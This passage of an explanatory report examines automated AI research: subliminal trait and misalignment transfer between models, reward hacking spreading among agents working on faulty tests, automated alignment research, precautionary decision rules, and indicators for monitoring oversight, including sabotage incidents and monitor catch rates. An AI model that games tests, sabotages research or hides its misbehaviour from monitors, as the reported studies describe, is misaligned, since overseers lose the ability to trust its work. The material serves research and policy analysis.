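Real models can partly keep a trait, and they can also inherit one that nobody meant to pass on. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an example called subliminal learning, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experimenters told a "teacher" model to love cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes picked up the teacher's preference for cats, although its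 training data never mentioned them.

If this happened between a model and its successor, developers could read all of the training data and find nothing wrong. The student must start from the same underlying model as the teacher or a closely matched one, but a company that uses one version of its model to train the next could easily meet that condition.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests on open models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually disappeared when they changed the standing instructions that the student had seen in training. This is good evidence that the effect is fragile, at least in the models they tested. Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it fine-tunes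 those with LoRA. More worryingly, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment itself could pass from a teacher to a student. The transfer was strongest when the training data came from the teacher's own model family, but it was also substantial with data from other models.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested a longer chain. They trained three copies of an open model to prefer owls, then produced ten generations from each. Every generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by the one before it. When asked to choose an animal, the three trained copies mentioned owls every time. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth.

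The decline also slowed. From the first generation to the fifth, each generation's rate was about 86% of the previous one's, and from the fifth to the tenth it was about 93%. These rates are noisy, but extrapolating from the early losses would have predicted about 14% by the tenth generation instead of the actual 21%.

When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standing instructions, the tenth generation never mentioned owls. A measurement of its internal activity still showed the trait, so someone who tested only its behaviour would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

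Anthropic fears that misalignment would grow as models build their successors, but the evidence on this is fairly reassuring. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including misalignment and sycophancy, and then repeatedly trained them on their own output. In ordinary training on examples, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. When a trait did grow, the model's writing usually became incoherent, and one model with a superstitious belief in luck eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis.

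Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. The growth mostly stopped when they restarted from the original model each round. Developers may therefore have some control over whether faults compound.

But these experiments used fairly small models and didn't select for performance. Real developers keep the versions that score best, so a fault that raises scores, such as cheating on tests, would be more likely to be kept than a fondness for owls.

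### Cheating in groups

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents working at the same time. The agents received programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Their instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

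Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents did more to stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82% of agents copied it despite a warning.

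The models' weights never changed, so Vaid's results concern how cheating spreads between fellow agents, not between generations of models. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of those that hadn't). The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the habit barely survived the handover. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would do lasting harm if they entered the training data for later models.

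One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. The difference may come from how Anthropic trained it, which would suggest that developers can prevent cheating from spreading this way.

For the other models, testing one agent alone would have been a poor guide to how a team behaves. A developer who measured a 7% cheating rate and then deployed a large team might have been very surprised, even though the model had not changed.

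### Three levels of outcome

Successors' capabilities are also hard to predict, partly because people have such different outcomes in mind. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group on recursive self-improvement at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group was supposed to list specific, achievable conditions for going ahead. One person couldn't imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part.

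Over two sessions, the others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that had little in common. Some were fairly concrete, such as better cybersecurity. Others were demanding, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One was that the AI wouldn't send out space probes to take over most of the universe, and Conitzer doesn't think this was a joke.

Conitzer suspects that the group couldn't settle on similar conditions because its members were imagining different levels of outcome:

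- AI becomes a much stronger version of what exists today. It proves theorems and breaks into computer systems far more easily, but it affects the physical world only through the kinds of connection that already exist.
- AI acts in the physical world by itself, perhaps running robot factories and building new ones, but still reasons in terms that people can understand.
- AI understands the world through concepts that people don't have. Even if it wanted their opinion, asking them might be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

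The process could also stall before reaching any of these levels. Conitzer isn't sure how anyone would argue that one level is likely and a higher one isn't. Genewein and colleagues reject the assumption that AI far beyond human level could do anything. It might still be unable to cure ageing, for example.

Better cybersecurity would help a lot if AI stayed mostly digital, but much less if it ran its own factories. The chess example would also be much less reassuring if an AI had concepts that people lack. Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would win because the rules of chess defined winning for both them and the program. If people couldn't describe what a system was aiming for, they would have no comparable way to predict what it would do.

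### Handing alignment research to AI

If people can't keep up with these systems, they may need AI to help align them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute describe a common version of this plan.

Developers would start with AI agents that can do alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The agents would help gather evidence that the next generation is safe. That generation would do the same for the one after it, and people would hand over more of the research each time. The hope is that if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, the existing agents can do the extra work needed to align it.

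Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. AI has already done some alignment research well, as in Anthropic's experiment on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one.

Anthropic considers known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, a natural place to study this automation. Public benchmarks already measure many of them, a shortage of researcher time slows progress, and the work is comparatively safe to automate. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on such failures. But the study covered only ten and didn't test whether the fixes would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

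Bowkis and colleagues object that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Alignment research involves judgements that people make badly and can't easily check, such as what today's honesty tests imply about a much more capable model. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers on such questions, the agents will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, leaving those that reviewers miss.

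A large body of evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose agents write ten papers, each giving a different reason to think the next model is safe, and each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more of this overlap because the agents share weights, data and training methods.

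Scientists often recover from shared mistakes. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity undermined it. But if a company wrongly concludes that a very capable model is safe and deploys it, people may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents more reliable at these judgements. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or break hard questions into parts that people can check. Both approaches have unsolved problems. It is hard to know whether a skill has carried over to a task that nobody can grade, and people who judge every part correctly may still combine the parts badly.

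Conitzer supports getting help from AI but thinks fully automated alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that will do all the later research is itself alignment research. It is the last piece that people would do, and they are unlikely to do it well if they don't understand the outcomes they are trying to avoid. If recursive self-improvement is going to happen anyway, Conitzer would rather have such an AI than not, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

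### If successors make the process safer

More capable systems could also make each generation safer than the last. In the earlier calculation, the chance of losing a trait stayed at 5% in every generation. Suppose instead that aligned AI researchers keep finding better safeguards, and the chance of a loss falls by a tenth with each generation. The trait then survives 50 generations with probability 0.60 instead of 0.08. After that, the probability hardly falls because losses have become rare.

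This is plausible, since many of the skills that help an AI system improve a design should also help it find the design's faults. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. The company's own engineers, whom it considers among the best in the world at this work, had missed them. Misaligned aims are harder to find than bugs, but a tireless reviewer that keeps improving could help greatly with both.

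Anthropic also suggests that if models can't find the safeguards they need, they might be wise enough to halt development. An aligned system that couldn't predict its successor's goals would have a good reason not to build it. It might also understand the danger better than the people in charge, and be less tempted by the chance to beat a rival company.

For this to work, the system would have to be well aligned when it made the decision, and people would have to respect its refusal. A company in a hurry could retrain the system or give the job to a more compliant one. Vaid mentions a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents in a research group reported a cheat to the others but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Vaid suggests giving honest agents a way to reverse the acceptance of a cheat. Developers could similarly give an AI system a way to pause work on its successor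 until people had reviewed its objection.

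## Precaution when the odds are unknown

If people can't predict what successor systems will do, they can't calculate the odds of a disaster, but they still have to decide whether to let the research go ahead. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have proposed several rules for decisions like this, mostly in debates about pollution and climate change.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes risk from uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no precise probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't even know all the outcomes. Automated AI research doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Forethought's estimates of how AI software could improve are consistent with progress either accelerating explosively or petering out,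 but they still provide some information.

Suppose a developer could hand its whole research programme to AI agents next month, with people reading only summaries. If this is harmless, the world gains 100 units of benefit from earlier cures and faster growth. If it is harmful, the world loses 1,000 units. If people stay in charge, the world neither gains nor loses. The numbers are invented to show where the rules lead to different choices.

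### The weak and strong precautionary principles

In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro agreed on a weak precautionary principle, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment. A government that applied this principle to AI couldn't refuse to monitor internal deployment merely because nobody had proved that automated research would accelerate, though it could refuse if the monitoring was too expensive or wouldn't work.

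In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version, the Wingspread statement. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, so the developer in the example would have to show that its plan was safe.

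A regulator can put the burden of proving safety on companies without requiring certainty. Shifting the burden gives companies a reason to look for evidence. If an activity counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, a company may prefer not to investigate. This argument is a good one for AI because the developers have most of the evidence.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If the developer holds back, a less careful rival might go first, or the world might wait longer for a defence against a biological weapon. Nobody has fully established these threats either, so the strong version would also require precautions against holding back.

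Critics therefore complain that the weak principle is trivial and the strong one incoherent. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the dilemma objection and finds most replies to it inadequate. One reply applies the principle only to threats that meet some minimum standard of evidence. But the harm from a precaution may meet that standard too, and then the principle recommends both taking the precaution and avoiding it.

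Another reply is to consider only the danger at hand. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is being cautious about infection, even if heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to leave out the resistance. Likewise, someone who counts only the dangers of building AI, or only the dangers of a rival building it first, gets a clear answer by ignoring the other set of dangers.

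### Maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Handing research to the agents could lose 1,000, while keeping people in charge gives 0 whatever happens, so someone using maximin would keep people in charge. The rule is attractive when nobody knows the odds because it needs only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities.

Maximin can also lead to very timid choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option pays 7 or 6, and another pays 15 or 5. A follower of maximin takes the first option to avoid the 5. But if the better outcome of each option has a probability of 99%, that person gives up an average of 14.9 for an average of 6.99.

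The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when maximin is reasonable, using conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Gardiner (2004) gave three conditions, and *A core precautionary principle* (2006) added a fourth:

1. People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
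3. The options they reject have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets the original three conditions. For the second, he cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling calculated that a permanent loss of 2% would delay a doubling of American income per head from 2060 to 2062. That delay is small compared with a possible catastrophe.

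Automated AI research meets some of these conditions better than others. Reliable probabilities don't exist, and almost anyone would find a permanent seizure of power unacceptable. Hopster finds that scholars of precaution all seem to accept the fourth condition. Automated AI research probably meets it too, since people with very different views at the Georgetown workshop agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible.

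The second condition is the difficult one to meet. Nobody has a figure like Schelling's for the cost of slowing AI research, and a patient whose illness AI might help cure cares a great deal about the gains. The condition could plausibly hold for a delay of a few weeks, but is much less plausible for a delay of decades.

Gardiner's conditions also assume that the cautious option guarantees an acceptable minimum. A company that stops by itself cannot guarantee that minimum if its rivals carry on. Maximin is therefore a better argument for an agreement that binds all the leading developers than for one company stopping alone.

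Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution has almost no downside and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every sensible rule favours it, so these cases don't help us decide harder ones. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also rejects Gardiner's approach and argues that a combination of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions about precaution better than his rule does.

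A stranger problem arises when the precaution might fail. Suppose stopping means a loss of 10 and may not prevent the disaster, because a rival could cause it anyway.

| | Research is harmless | Harmful, and stopping prevents it | Harmful, but a rival does it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Stop | −10 | −10 | −1,010 |

The worst outcome of stopping is now 10 worse than the worst outcome of proceeding, so someone using maximin would proceed. They would give up a real chance of preventing a disaster to avoid wasting 10 if the disaster happens anyway.

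Minimax regret avoids this result. Regret is the difference between what a person gets and the best they could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The developer's regret could reach 990 if it proceeds but at most 110 if it stops, so under this rule it should stop.

Advocates of precaution disagree about which rule to use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a chemical might save a dying lake but would harm the animals that drink there. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, while maximin favours leaving the lake alone. Hansson thinks leaving it alone is the precautionary choice, because adding the chemical could lead to the worst outcome.

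### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the agents' research has a 5% chance of being harmful, the expected value of proceeding is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

This is better than 0, so the developer should go ahead. Unlike maximin, this rule counts the benefits in full, and it avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes.

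But the answer depends on a probability nobody knows. Proceeding breaks even when the chance of harm is one in eleven, or about 9%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% would go ahead, someone who puts it at 10% would not, and no existing measurement could show who is right.

The values are uncertain too. Economists usually discount future costs, often by several per cent a year. Gardiner relays a calculation that, at a discount rate of 5%, losing all the real estate in Denmark to a flood in 500 years' time, a loss of about $238 billion, would count as only $6 today. If people permanently lost control of AI, much of the harm could fall on future generations, so an analyst could remove most of it from the estimate by choosing a high enough rate.

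Very large losses cause the opposite problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion units has an expected loss of 1,000, which outweighs an almost certain gain of 100. Anyone who can imagine a bigger catastrophe can win the argument without evidence that it is likely. An opponent can do the same by imagining that the precaution causes an even worse catastrophe, perhaps by delaying an invention that would have saved humanity.

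Considering only realistic threats helps, although nobody has found an obvious place to draw the line. The problem is also less serious for automated AI research than it may seem, because a 5% or 10% chance isn't tiny. An argument for precaution that works at those odds doesn't depend on one-in-a-billion scenarios, and any argument that does deserves suspicion.

*Maximin*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the maximin rule is generally bad for regulation because it tends to reduce well-being. But the rule becomes attractive when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then also favour eliminating them. In the article's example, this happens once the chance of harm passes one in eleven.

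### Extra caution about catastrophes

Sunstein supports precaution in some cases. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues for three reasons that it makes sense to take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible.

One reason for precaution is that people sometimes give too little weight to unlikely catastrophic losses. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 is as bad, on average, as a certain loss of 50, but it is easy to dismiss because it probably won't happen. This supports calculating the expected value properly, which in the example still favours proceeding.

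Politicians also have a reason to delay, because they would face the downsides of a precaution immediately, while the benefits might come long after they leave office. If automated research accelerates within a few years, its benefits and harms could come much sooner than those of climate change. But a politician who prevents a disaster may still get little credit, because voters won't see what would have happened.

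Sunstein's remaining reason rests on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. When nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people may reasonably give the worst case more weight than its expected value would justify.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) examines why people might favor precaution when the odds are unknown. They might dislike not knowing the odds, or they might care more about bad outcomes even when they know the odds. Suppose researchers established that the chance of harm was 5%. Someone who only disliked not knowing would then have no reason for extra caution, while someone who cared more about bad outcomes would have as much reason as before. The paper argues that caring more about bad outcomes is the better foundation for precaution. If that is right, better measurements of automated research won't settle every disagreement, because people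 who accept the same figures may still differ on how much danger is tolerable.

### Proportionality

Steel tries to keep the strong principle's ability to recommend action while avoiding its contradictions. In his account, every application of the principle has to specify how serious the harm is, how much evidence is necessary, and what precaution to take. These can vary from case to case, but uncertainty must never be a reason for endless delay.

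The precaution must also be proportionate to how plausible and how severe the threat is. Steel divides this into two requirements. Consistency requires that the reasoning for a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

Suppose a government adopts the rule that it should stop any activity if there is credible evidence that the activity could cause irreversible catastrophe. It then considers banning all advanced AI research within its borders. If there is equally credible evidence that the ban would help a reckless foreign developer cause the same catastrophe, the rule also counts against the ban, and the ban fails the consistency test. An international ban might pass if countries could enforce it.

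A requirement to report dangerous incidents to the government has a much better chance of passing. It could waste money or expose trade secrets, but it is hard to see how it could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel would have a government choose its safety target first and define harm as failing to meet it. Efficiency would then not favour doing almost nothing just because that is usually cheapest. Officials setting a limit on arsenic in drinking water, for example, would first decide how much illness was acceptable, then rule out any limit that left too many people ill, however cheap it was.

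AI researchers have no comparable target. Nobody can yet measure how much a given level of human review reduces the chance of losing control, let alone say which level is enough. Steel's method therefore works better for rejecting self-defeating precautions than for choosing among the rest.

### What delay costs

Delay can also lead to deaths. IFP, which favours preparing for automated AI research, warns that slowing AI development could mean giving up faster growth and new cures. If a drug would save 200,000 people a year and a slowdown delays it by a year, 200,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. They matter just as much as the victims of an accident, although they are harder to identify.

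The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004, largely in response to the precautionary principle. He starts from the view that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. He argues that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the benefits lost to the restriction, and choose measures in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm. He would also judge the risks of new technology by the same standard as natural risks such as disease.

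In the example, someone following More would let the developer proceed unless there was evidence for stopping it, while the Wingspread group would want evidence before letting it start. The two approaches are closer on other points, since More accepts proportionate restrictions and Steel wants precautions to impose as little burden as possible.

The proactionary principle works well when people can learn from accidents. Engineers made aircraft much safer by studying crashes, and every crash left the rest of the world able to carry on. But if the first serious accident permanently took control away from people, nobody could apply the lesson.

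How much people would lose from a slowdown also depends on what else limits progress. If clinical trials set the pace of new medicines, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, slowing AI research would delay new cures less than people might fear. IFP adds that a developer could move its chips and staff to applying existing AI, so people would still get some of the benefits.

### When waiting is worth its price

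Someone who accepts all of More's points about the harm of delay may still have a reason to wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), considers decisions that people can't undo. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates their model using a piece of land that its owner can develop now or later.

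Development is permanent, while preserved land can still be developed later. Let D be the future benefit of development and P the future benefit of preservation. If the owner waits and learns what both are worth, the expected benefit is the average of whichever turns out to be larger, written E[max(D, P)]. If waiting teaches the owner nothing, the best available choice is the option with the higher average, written max(E[D], E[P]). Option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known, is the difference:

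E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Suppose development will be worth either 10 or −10, with equal probability, and preservation is worth 0. An owner who never learns which it is can expect an average of 0 from either choice. An owner who learns before choosing will develop in the good case and preserve in the bad one, for an average of 5, so the option value is 5. Option value is never negative, and it doesn't depend on a cautious temperament, since even an owner who cared only about averages would pay up to 5 to wait.

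In the AI example, handing over the research corresponds to developing the land. Proceeding immediately gains 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.05, for an expected 45. Suppose the developer can instead wait six months, at a cost of 10, and test the agents. If their research would be harmful, the tests detect this with probability d, and the developer cancels the plan. The tests never raise a false alarm. The expected value of waiting is then

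95 − 50 × (1 − d) − 10 = 35 + 50d

| Chance of detecting harm (d) | Value of waiting | Value of proceeding now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 45 |
| 1 | 85 | 45 |

Waiting six months is better only if testing in that time catches more than a fifth of the harmful cases (d > 0.2). If the developer does nothing useful in that time, it loses 10 and then takes the same risk. If it runs a test that catches half of the harmful cases, waiting leaves it 15 better off.

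Delay is worthwhile only if people use it to learn something or to prepare. Suppose the tests find nothing, but the developer uses the six months to strengthen its security, which reduces any harm by a fraction s. The expected value of waiting is then 35 + 50s, so waiting is worthwhile if s is more than a fifth.

The result depends on the assumptions. If the tests also wrongly flag one in ten harmless projects, and the developer cancels those too, d has to exceed 0.39. If the chance of harm is only 0.5%, delay isn't worthwhile even with perfect detection, because it prevents an expected loss of 5 but causes a loss of 10. People who consider a disaster very unlikely can therefore consistently oppose even a well-planned delay.

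Fisher explains that waiting has value in this model only because the owner learns something by it, and that the information has value only because the owner can still change the plan. In AI oversight, a government that can detect danger but can't act on it therefore has a d of zero for practical purposes, and so does a company whose managers have already decided to go ahead whatever the tests show. Whether useful evidence would arrive in time is a separate question.

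Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that a decision's benefits and costs may both be irreversible. A developer that waits six months might lose its lead permanently, and if a rival hands its own research to AI in the meantime, the world runs the risk anyway. Waiting does much more to keep the choice open if other developers wait too.

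### Collingridge's dilemma

People can't always wait until they know enough, because technologies get harder to change as they spread. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people could easily change a technology but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they do know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

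In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission on the motor car was especially worried about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. It would have been fairly easy to design towns differently then, but the commission couldn't foresee how completely cars would reshape them. Later planners understood this well, but by then they had to deal with millions of drivers and the suburbs built around cars.

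The United States had a similar problem with its greenhouse gas emissions. According to Gardiner, much of the equipment that made its targets for 2008 to 2012 hard to meet dated from after 1992, when the country had already committed to stabilising emissions. By the end of 2000 it would already have built about four-fifths of the power plants that would supply its electricity in 2010.

AI research may already be getting harder to change. METR found in its productivity trial that some developers already refuse to work without AI. If a company's engineers stop practising a skill, or its managers plan for the output of thousands of agents, going back to human research gets harder every year. Nobody knows what fully automated research would do, so AI research could become hard to change before its effects are understood.

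The dilemma can sometimes be overcome. Governments phased out leaded petrol after decades of use, once substitutes were available. If AI research accelerated sharply, however, there might be only months between the first clear evidence of trouble and the point where change became very difficult.

Collingridge advised choosing options that leave mistakes easy to notice and correct. A developer could follow this advice by automating one part of its research at a time and keeping enough people who can still do each part themselves. This would slow the developer somewhat, but much less than stopping would.

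### Five criteria for acting early

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for IFP, suggest a practical way to choose measures before anyone knows how serious the danger is. An early measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
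3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

The fourth criterion resembles Steel's consistency test, because a measure that holds back only careful developers could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. The third criterion lets people act without agreeing on the odds. If a measure is useful either way, people who put the chance of disaster at 1% and people who put it at 30% can both support it.

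IFP itself proposes expanding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main centre for AI expertise and evaluation, to 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. This proposal mostly passes. Hiring experts doesn't restrict any research or slow anyone's use of AI. The experts would be useful even if research automation stalled, because other agencies need help understanding what AI means for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The expansion also wouldn't hold back cautious companies, as long as the centre examined reckless ones just as closely.

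The proposal meets the fifth criterion less well. IFP also wants the centre to place staff inside the frontier developers, sign contracts with them and advise on export controls. Officials who worked so closely with a few large companies might start to favour them over smaller competitors. Clear rules on conflicts of interest would reduce this risk, so the risk is more a reason to design the centre carefully than to reject it.

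A ban on new AI data centres does much worse, and IFP gives it as an example of a poorly reasoned response. The same data centre can train a dangerous model or run a hospital's software, so the ban would also stop harmless work and slow the spread of existing AI. If the danger never appeared, the ban would be very costly. If only one country adopted it, less cautious countries would gain an advantage. It might not need much new bureaucracy, but it would favour companies that already had plenty of chips.

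The ban might not even protect people from automated research. Companies could keep using their existing data centres, and if they thought automated research was the best way to beat their rivals, they might take computing power away from customers to do more of it.

These criteria suit someone who is unsure how great the danger is, but not someone with strong evidence that catastrophe is close, because almost any measure strong enough to prevent it would be expensive and would slow some useful work. Fist and colleagues intend the criteria for near-term policies, and accept that the trade-offs would be very different if automated research began to cause serious harm.

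## What monitoring would involve

A government can't tell whether automated AI research has become dangerous without evidence from the companies doing it. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what those companies choose to release. Companies don't collect some of the useful evidence because they would gain little from it. Monitoring therefore requires good measurements and a way for independent people to see them.

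### Leading and trailing indicators

A leading indicator changes before research becomes more automated, and a trailing indicator changes afterwards. Tests of what AI can do are leading indicators, since a model has to be able to do a task before a company can give it that task. Figures on how a company uses its models are trailing indicators.

Toner and colleagues particularly want better tests of long tasks, messy tasks and the ability to learn new facts and skills on the job. METR's time horizon already measures long tasks. A task is messy if its instructions are vague, it depends on a lot of context, it involves other people, or its success is hard to judge. Planning next quarter's research is messy, while making a program run faster usually isn't. Existing tests include few messy tasks because such tasks are hard to grade, so a model could do very well on most tests long before it could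 run a research project.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which overlap with the workshop's list. One compares people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks. If people mostly check the AI's work and the results are better than the AI's alone, their checking is still useful. The paper also suggests scoring safety research separately from capabilities research, since AI may speed up one more than the other.

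| Indicator | Type | What an increase could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Success on long tasks | Leading | AI may soon take over whole projects |
| Success on messy tasks | Leading | AI may soon do work that people can't fully specify |
| Share of computing power used for AI-designed experiments | Trailing | Managers trust AI's research ideas more |
| Frequency of human review | Trailing | People are checking more of the AI's work |
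| Gap between internal and public models | Trailing | Outsiders are judging progress by weaker models |
| Incidents in which AI undermines research | Trailing | The research needs closer oversight |

Trailing indicators describe real work more accurately than tests do. But once these indicators look alarming, there may be little time left to act. Employment figures could be especially slow to change, because a company might stop giving its junior engineers important work long before it laid any of them off.

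An indicator, such as AI's share of research work, can also move very little while something important changes. In the earlier Amdahl's law example, that share rose by only nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, while research went from nine times its original speed to about 50 times.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing an AI system's code for errors. A company with enough experts and tools to do this may still skip it to save time or money.

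Suppose a company makes 100 changes a week that need careful human review, and people review 90 of them, leaving a gap of 10. AI then raises the number of changes to 500, and researchers who no longer have to write code find time to review 200. Reviews have more than doubled, but the gap has grown to 300. If the company then develops automated tests good enough that 350 of the changes no longer need human review, only 150 do, and the gap disappears.

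Automation can widen the gap in other ways. AI's results may be harder to understand, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If progress speeds up, each decision may also matter more, because the next model could be a much bigger step than new models are today.

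Automation could also narrow the gap. AI systems leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI systems may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. Researchers could spend the time they save on oversight, but they could just as easily spend it making models more capable.

### Three indicators and how they mislead

A company could label every job on its chips with whoever designed it and publish the percentage of computing power that went to AI-designed experiments each quarter. The labels would often be debatable. If a researcher asks an AI for ten ideas, picks one and lets the AI write the code, two companies could reasonably classify the experiment differently.

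A single large job could also distort the figure. Suppose AI-designed experiments use 60 of a company's 100 units of computing power. If the company then adds a human-designed training run that uses another 200 units, AI's share falls from 60% to 20%, although AI is doing as much as before.

Chan and colleagues suggest a simpler figure, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing power. Accountants already have the numbers, but the percentage also depends on prices. A company that spends $700 million on computing power and $300 million on everything else spends 70% on computing power. If the same computing power cost half as much, that share would fall to 54% without any change in who did the work.

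For human review, a company could report what percentage of AI-written changes a person checks before use, and how many of the checked and unchecked changes later turn out to be faulty. But a check can be anything from a detailed audit to a quick glance. Bodkin and colleagues found that in public code from open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of ordinary contributors' changes with no detected AI use, both in early 2024 and in mid-2026. Reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half, however, so the steady review rate may have hidden a fall in attention.

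Fewer comments per line don't prove that reviewers were careless, since some code needs less discussion. They may even have worked harder. If the amount of code triples while comments per line halve, reviewers write 50% more comments in total but still examine each line less closely. Frontier developers may also review code quite differently from open-source projects.

A company could report each incident in which AI undermines research, perhaps by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its own misbehaviour, along with its severity, the task, and how someone discovered it. But the number of incidents is harder still to interpret. If the company catches 20 of 100 attempts one year and 30 of 50 the next, the reported number rises by half even though the real number has fallen by half.

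Another of the 14 metrics could help with this. A company can tell an AI to attempt sabotage in a realistic copy of its systems, and measure how often its monitoring catches the attempt. If the monitoring caught 20% of these tests in the first year and 60% in the second, outsiders could estimate that the real number of attempts had probably fallen from about 100 to 50. This estimate would be too low if models that misbehave without instructions are better at hiding it than models told to misbehave. It would still be much better than ranking companies by their raw counts, which would reward companies that didn't look for sabotage.

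### Voluntary disclosure

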